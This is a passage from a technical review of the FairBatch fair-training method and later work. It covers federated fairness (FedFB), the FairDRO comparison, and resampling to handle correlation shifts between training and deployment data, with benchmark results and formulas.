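Zeng and colleagues adapted FairBatch for organisations, such as hospitals or government agencies, that may not be allowed to share their records. Their version, FedFB, uses federated learning, in which each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and a central server repeatedly averages the copies.

Zeng and colleagues prove that if each organisation runs FairBatch only on its own data, the resulting models can each be fair on that data but combine into one that is unfair overall. In FedFB, each organisation therefore sends the server a few numbers summarising the model's errors on each group, along with its model. The server adds up these numbers, adjusts the λs for everyone and sends the λs back with the averaged model. FedFB still gave good results when the numbers were rounded to 10 bits so that they reveal less about the data.

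They tested FedFB on demographic parity with a very small neural network, splitting each dataset between two or three organisations. On Adult, FedFB reduced disparity from 0.153 to 0.028, while accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.4%. Running FairBatch separately at each organisation and averaging the models reduced disparity only to 0.123, while running it on the pooled data reduced it to 0.010. On COMPAS, the separate runs had lower disparity than FedFB (0.059 against 0.086) but were slightly less accurate.

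FedFB and pooled FairBatch both scored 88.3% on a third dataset, Bank, with a disparity of 0.000, and neither figure varied between runs. About 88% of the customers in that dataset turned down the bank's offer, so both models had probably learned to predict "no" for everyone.

These tests also partly repeat the original ones, though not independently, since Kangwook Lee worked on both. On pooled COMPAS data, FairBatch reached a disparity of 0.036, the same as in the 2021 paper, but this time it lost accuracy, scoring 61.6% against 65.5% for ordinary federated training. Zeng and colleagues used more records (7,214), prepared them differently and trained a different kind of model, so FairBatch's ability to improve fairness on COMPAS without losing accuracy may depend on such choices.

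FairBatch can only repeat the examples it has, so resampling may not help much when a group is small. Roh and Whang have since worked on fairness with generated data. In *Dr-Fairness*, Roh, Nie and colleagues (2023) train on a mixture of real and generated examples and adjust the proportions during training. They report that the method uses less generated data when that data is of poor quality.

Kim, Roh and colleagues (2024) found in *PFGuard* that fairness and privacy methods can work against each other in models that generate data. A fairness method may amplify an example from a minority group, and a privacy method may then suppress it. FairBatch also amplifies small groups, so combining it with privacy protection could cause the same problem.

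### An outside comparison

Jung and colleagues, at Seoul National University and the internet company Naver, have no connection with FairBatch. They object that most reweighting methods, including FairBatch, lack a sound theoretical justification for enforcing group fairness and may perform poorly on some benchmarks.

The theoretical criticism is too broad, because FairBatch has a proof for equal opportunity between two groups. But the criticism is justified for the cases that Jung and colleagues tested, which all need at least two λs and sometimes involve neural networks and four or five groups.

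Their own method, FairDRO, puts the unfairness directly into the training objective. With two groups, it amounts to minimising the following for each true label, where L₀ and L₁ are the groups' losses and ρ is a setting that the user chooses:

(L₀ + L₁)/2 + (√ρ/2) · | L₀ − L₁ |

This is the same as weighting the worse-off group by (1 + √ρ)/2 and the other group by (1 − √ρ)/2. The link to fairness is clearer than in FairBatch, but exact only for 0/1 error. FairDRO sets the weights using 0/1 error but trains the model with a smooth loss, so it too has a gap between theory and practice.

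Jung and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets and averaged the results over four runs. They measured unfairness by finding the largest accuracy gap between any two groups for each true label, then averaging those gaps over the labels. In the earlier bank example, the gaps were 0 and 25 percentage points, so unfairness would be 12.5 points. They weighted every combination of label and group equally when calculating accuracy, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer. For each method, they reported the fairest model that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training.

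| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | FairBatch | FairDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 81.95% / 6.83 | 81.63% / 5.75 | 79.23% / 1.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 63.29% / 14.51 | 62.38% / 6.71 | 61.97% / 5.20 |
| UTKFace (age), ethnicity | 78.83% / 19.42 | 78.04% / 15.92 | 79.48% / 14.25 |
| CelebA (hair colour), gender | 85.80% / 14.24 | 83.85% / 10.62 | 87.95% / 2.57 |
| CivilComments (toxicity), ethnicity | 78.12% / 12.24 | 77.18% / 18.91 | 77.65% / 7.07 |

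FairBatch narrowed the gap on four datasets. On UTKFace, only FairDRO had a smaller gap. But on CivilComments, a set of online comments that mention ethnic groups, FairBatch made the gap considerably wider. Possible causes include the batch size of 24, which leaves very few examples for each of the ten combinations of label and group, and training for only three epochs. Label bias correction, which also reweights, had the smallest gap on this dataset, at 7.04, so reweighting itself was not the problem.

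FairDRO's large lead on Adult comes from allowing negative weights. When ρ is above 1, the better-off group's weight becomes negative, and training then rewards the model for making mistakes on that group. FairBatch can't do this, since a group's share of a batch can't fall below zero. When Jung and colleagues ruled out negative weights, FairDRO's gap on Adult was 5.76, almost the same as FairBatch's. Allowing them reduced the gap to 1.99, but also lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 75.6% for the combination of label and group that the model already served worst. Many people who care about fairness would not accept worse predictions for those people in exchange for a smaller gap.

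FairBatch's improvements were smaller in Jung and colleagues' tests than in those by its inventors, Roh and colleagues. For equalized odds, Roh and colleagues reduced disparity by 78% on COMPAS and 36% on AdultCensus, while Jung and colleagues reduced it by 54% and 16% on their measure. The two COMPAS results concern different disparities because Jung and colleagues grouped defendants by race instead of gender.

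The starting points also differed, because Jung and colleagues gave every combination of label and group equal weight even in "ordinary" training, which already does part of what FairBatch does. Tuning may also have mattered. Jung and colleagues searched for FairBatch's step size α between 0.001 and 100, whereas FairBatch used a range of 0.0001 to 0.05. Most of the wider range is useless because λ never exceeds 1, and it leaves out the smallest steps FairBatch tried.

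## Fair training when the link between group and outcome changes

In the tests described so far, the training and test examples came from the same dataset. But a bank that trains a classifier on past customers will use it on future ones, and by then the link between group and repayment may have changed. The equality that FairBatch, fairness constraints or adversarial debiasing achieves on the training data may then not hold for the new customers. In 2023, Roh and colleagues analysed this problem and proposed resampling the training data before running any of these methods.

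### How correlation limits a fair classifier

Roh and colleagues measure the link between label y and group z with Pearson's correlation coefficient, ρ. A correlation shift is any difference in ρ between the training and deployment data. Their method works with a simpler number, the correlation constant:

c = Pr(y = 1 | z = 1) − Pr(y = 1 | z = 0)

This is the rate of positive labels in group 1 minus the rate in group 0. The two measures are related by

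ρ = c · √( Pr(z = 1) Pr(z = 0) / [ Pr(y = 1) Pr(y = 0) ] )

so ρ is proportional to c as long as the group sizes and the overall rate of positive labels stay the same.

Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants. In group 1, 60% would repay a loan, and in group 0, 20% would, so the difference, c, is 0.4. To satisfy demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same fraction a of each group. It then makes the wrong decision for at least |a − 0.6| of group 1 and at least |a − 0.2| of group 0. These add up to at least 0.4 for every a, so the average error is at least 20%, and no classifier that satisfies demographic parity can exceed 80% accuracy. If the repayment rates were 50% and 30%, c would be 0.2 and the maximum accuracy would be 90%.

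In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their actual positive rates. The errors may all fall in one group. For example, a bank that lent to 60% of both groups could be right about everyone in group 1 and wrong about 40% of group 0.

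Corollary 3 in the 2023 paper is a less exact version of the same point. With group sizes and the overall positive rate fixed, a higher correlation between label and group worsens the tradeoff between accuracy and demographic parity. The corollary builds on work by Menon and Williamson, who showed that the tradeoff depends on how closely labels and groups align.

A correlation shift can therefore make a classifier unfair and leave it less accurate than a fair classifier could be. Suppose the bank reaches the 80% accuracy ceiling by lending to 40% of each group. In group 1, it lends to two-thirds of the good payers and no one else. In group 0, it lends to all the good payers and a quarter of the future defaulters. Then the repayment rate changes to 0.5 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. If the classifier treats each kind of applicant as before, it now lends to 33% of group 1 and 47.5% of group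 0, a disparity of 0.07. Its accuracy rises only to 83%, although a fair classifier could now reach 90%.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a classifier that beats chance in both groups can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the groups' positive rates change only if the two changes are in one particular, positive ratio. The proof assumes that people with the same label and group have the same mix of features before and after. When c changes but the group sizes and overall positive rate do not, one group's positive rate rises while the other's falls. The ratio is then negative, so such a classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change.

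It is harder still to satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together. By Proposition 6 in the 2023 paper, if the gap between the groups is at most ε on both measures, then within each group

|c| · | Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z) | ≤ 2ε

The second factor is the classifier's acceptance rate for positives minus its acceptance rate for negatives. With c = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, this difference can't exceed 0.25, so a bank that lent to 60% of good payers would have to lend to at least 35% of defaulters. With c = 0.2 and the same ε, the limit is 0.5.

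Equalized odds alone sets no such limit, as Roh and colleagues concede, because a perfect classifier satisfies it at any correlation. But they point out that real classifiers are imperfect, and on artificial data they found that a higher correlation worsened FairBatch's tradeoff between accuracy and equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues measured how much each criterion lowers a model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive above a random negative. They enforced each criterion by adjusting the model's internal representation of people. On the Adult dataset, making the representation alike across groups, which produces demographic parity, lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. Making it alike only among people with the same label, which produces equalized odds, lowered AUROC to 0.86.

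Equalized odds also continues to hold under the kind of shift that Asiaee and Aryan studied. If the distribution of features within each combination of label and group doesn't change, neither do the classifier's error rates for that combination. An engineer who needs only equalized odds may therefore have little use for the 2023 method. Its tests under shift cover demographic parity, alone or together with equalized odds.

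### Resampling to match the new correlation

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the label and group of some people from the deployment population and estimate the new c, either as a single number or as a range.
2. Find new proportions for the four combinations of label and group that give the new c and are as close as possible to the old ones, measured by the sum of squared differences. The overall positive rate and the group sizes may change only within set limits (0.1 in the experiments).
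3. Draw a new training set from the old one in those proportions.
4. Train on it with FairBatch or any other in-processing method.

In the bank example, positives in groups 1 and 0 make up .30 and .10 of the training data, and negatives make up .20 and .40. If the overall positive rate and the group sizes must stay exactly the same, only one set of proportions gives c = 0.2: .25, .15, .25 and .35, in the same order. A training set of 1,000 would then include 150 good payers from group 0 instead of 100, and 250 from group 1 instead of 300. A classifier with perfect demographic parity can be at most 90% accurate on the new data.

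The second step is hard to compute because the condition on c involves fractions, and multiplying them out leaves products of unknown proportions, which make the problem non-convex. Roh and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation. They list the four proportions in a vector x and replace the products with the entries of a matrix X. Instead of requiring X to equal xxᵀ, they require only that X − xxᵀ have no negative eigenvalues. The relaxed problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. Its solution could miss the target c, but on artificial data the resampled c was 0.1796 for a target of 0.1800.

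Reweighing also changes the four proportions, but it always removes the correlation completely. In the example, it would give .20, .20, .30 and .30, so that both groups have a positive rate of 0.4. The two methods agree if c is 0 in the deployment data. Otherwise, reweighing trains the model on proportions that don't match the deployment data.

Removing the correlation from the data also does not guarantee equal predictions, so Roh and colleagues leave the remaining unfairness to a second method. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports a test in which one group had a higher positive rate and reweighting cut the difference in positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

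When the second method is FairBatch, it sets its own proportions in each batch, so the resampled proportions are not final. Resampling mainly changes the data on which FairBatch measures demographic parity. FairBatch then adjusts its batches to suit the deployment population instead of the old one.

### Tests with a known correlation

Roh and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and averaged the results over five random seeds. They resampled the test data within each combination of label and group so that c was half its training value, and they gave the method the exact new c. These conditions favour the method because the test data differ from the training data in just the way it corrects for.

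The follow-up paper also compares its method with Shifty, which Giguere and colleagues designed for populations whose group sizes change. Shifty trains candidate models on the original data and keeps only those that pass a fairness test for the deployment population. In this comparison, Shifty was also given the exact test distribution. The table gives accuracy and demographic parity disparity.

| Method | Artificial data | COMPAS | AdultCensus |
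|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 86.5% / 0.173 | 66.0% / 0.129 | 82.4% / 0.074 |
| FairBatch | 82.1% / 0.048 | 64.7% / 0.038 | 82.5% / 0.017 |
| Reweighing, then FairBatch | 85.9% / 0.055 | 65.3% / 0.094 | 81.8% / 0.020 |
| FairBatch with Shifty | 83.8% / 0.024 | 64.7% / 0.029 | – |
| Resampling, then FairBatch | 83.6% / 0.003 | 64.8% / 0.027 | 82.4% / 0.008 |
| FairBatch trained on the test distribution | 83.8% / 0.003 | 65.9% / 0.012 | – |

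On the artificial data, resampling did almost as well as training on the test distribution. The COMPAS result is much less impressive. Resampling lowered disparity by 0.011, but FairBatch's disparity varied by 0.013 between runs, and Shifty's disparity was within 0.002 of resampling's. Resampling had a clearer lead on COMPAS when the models had to satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together, with a disparity of 0.130, compared with 0.162 for Shifty and 0.187 for FairBatch alone.

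Resampling also helps methods other than FairBatch. Across three in-processing methods, three datasets and two fairness targets, it lowered the disparity in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two exceptions, a tie and a slight increase, both involved adversarial debiasing.

The size of the shift matters a lot. When c in the artificial test data fell to a tenth of its training value, FairBatch had a disparity of 0.108 on its own and 0.003 with resampling.

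In another test, Roh and colleagues halved the correlation by reassigning people's groups while leaving features and labels unchanged. This alters the mix of features within each group, so resampling can't fully reproduce the change. Even so, FairBatch's demographic parity disparity fell from 0.051 to 0.015, compared with 0.036 after reweighing.

### When the correlation rises or the estimate is wrong

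If c is higher in deployment than in training, FairBatch alone leaves the model unfair, because the training data contain less bias than the deployment data. Roh and colleagues raised c on the artificial data to as much as 150% of its training value. Resampling restored fairness but reduced accuracy somewhat. Part of that loss is unavoidable, since a higher c lowers the maximum accuracy of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity.

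A wrong estimate of c is a more practical worry. In one experiment, the true c was 60% of its training value, and the researchers gave the method estimates ranging from 10% to 70%. On both the artificial data and COMPAS, the method improved fairness over FairBatch alone only when the estimate was above 30%. The researchers conclude that errors of around 10 percentage points do no harm, but acknowledge that the method may not help when the estimate is far off.

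Reweighing can also increase disparity. It amounts to assuming that c is 0. When the true c was half its training value, reweighing before FairBatch raised the disparity on COMPAS from 0.038 to 0.094. On the artificial data, it raised the disparity only from 0.048 to 0.055 and improved accuracy.

### Income data from two decades

The most realistic test uses two real populations. Roh and colleagues trained on AdultCensus, from the 1990s, and tested on ACSIncome, a dataset of American incomes from the 2010s that Ding and colleagues published in 2021. Both the correlation and the features differ between the datasets. FairBatch alone had an accuracy of 64.3% and a demographic parity disparity of 0.128. With resampling, accuracy rose to 69.4% and disparity fell to 0.068. FairBatch trained on the newer data reached 70.4% and 0.044, so resampling appears to have closed most of the gap between training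 on the old data and training on the new.

For this test the researchers estimated c from 1,000 people in the newer data. They got 0.140, very close to the true value of 0.147. But they would not have known how close it was, and their own formula gives a wide margin of error. By Theorem 11, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √( (2/n) · ln(4/δ) )

and n is the number of people sampled from the smaller group. With 1,000 people, n is at most 500, so the 90% margin is at least 0.12. The range for c then runs from about 0.02 to 0.26.

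Roh and colleagues state in an appendix that they gave the method the whole range of c. If the training value of c already lies inside that range, the closest acceptable proportions are the original ones. Resampling would then only redraw the old data at random, which could not explain a gain of five percentage points in accuracy. In a separate test on artificial data, a very wide range did make the results converge to those of FairBatch alone.

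The researchers do not report c for AdultCensus, so it is unclear whether the training c is inside the range. In the 2021 results, plain logistic regression had a demographic parity disparity of 0.125 on this dataset. Since about two-thirds of the people are men, its positive rates for men and women must have differed by about 0.19. If the true labels differ by a similar amount, the training c is inside the range, but a model's predictions can exaggerate or understate the gap in the labels.

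A tighter margin would make the range more useful. Theorem 11 uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for any positive rates. The usual normal approximation would give a 90% margin of at most 0.05 with 500 people per group, while the published formula would require about 3,000.

### The need for fresh labels

Even 1,000 labelled people may be hard to find. A bank learns who repays only after months or years, and a court must wait two years to learn who reoffends within two years. By then c may have changed again. The bank also gets labels only for the applicants it accepted. Roh and colleagues assume that some new data is available, as is common in systems that monitor a stream of data for changes.

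Asiaee and Aryan avoid the wait by estimating each group's new positive rate from unlabelled people. One of their two methods uses the classifier's known error rates. If the classifier accepted 80% of a group's positives and 20% of its negatives in the old data, and now accepts 38% of the group, the new positive rate must be (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. They then correct the model's predicted probabilities and choose a separate cut-off for each group so that both groups have the same acceptance rate.

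On Adult data with positive rates shifted to 0.15 and 0.40, this reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The starting model had no fairness training, so the reduction isn't comparable with those in the 2023 paper. Most of the reduction may come from the separate cut-offs rather than the correction. On artificial data, the cut-offs alone reduced the gap from 0.106 to 0.023, and adding the correction reduced it only to 0.020.

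The arithmetic works only if the classifier's error rates within each group have stayed the same, which an organisation can't check without labels. Like other post-processing methods, this one also requires each applicant's group when it makes a decision. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes another way to build classifiers without labelled deployment data. In simulations, this approach generally did better than reweighting the old examples, except on recall, the share of actual positives that a classifier finds.

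### Reception

Roh and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they "introduce" the notion of correlation shifts, but in the published abstract that they "utilize" it. Others have still credited them with the idea, though often under a different name. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists it as "dependence shift", cites the 2023 paper as its source and classes the method as reweighting. The survey also warns that a classifier may fail when the correlation is stronger in deployment than in training. The results for FairBatch alone match this warning, but resampling restored fairness in that case, with some loss of accuracy.

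Researchers have not yet settled on a name for this shift. *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (2023) uses "dependence shift", while *Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (2024) keeps "correlation shift". Both combine it with covariate shift, a change in the features themselves, and aim for classifiers that stay fair in populations absent from the training data. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses "conditional probability shift" for a more general version, in which the link between the label and any chosen features may change.

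In later work, Asiaee and Aryan study nearly the same shift without citing the 2023 paper. They compare their method with an unadjusted model, with cut-offs chosen without the correction and with cut-offs tuned on labelled deployment data, but not with resampling. Their results therefore do not show whether an organisation with a few fresh labels should prefer their method or resampling.
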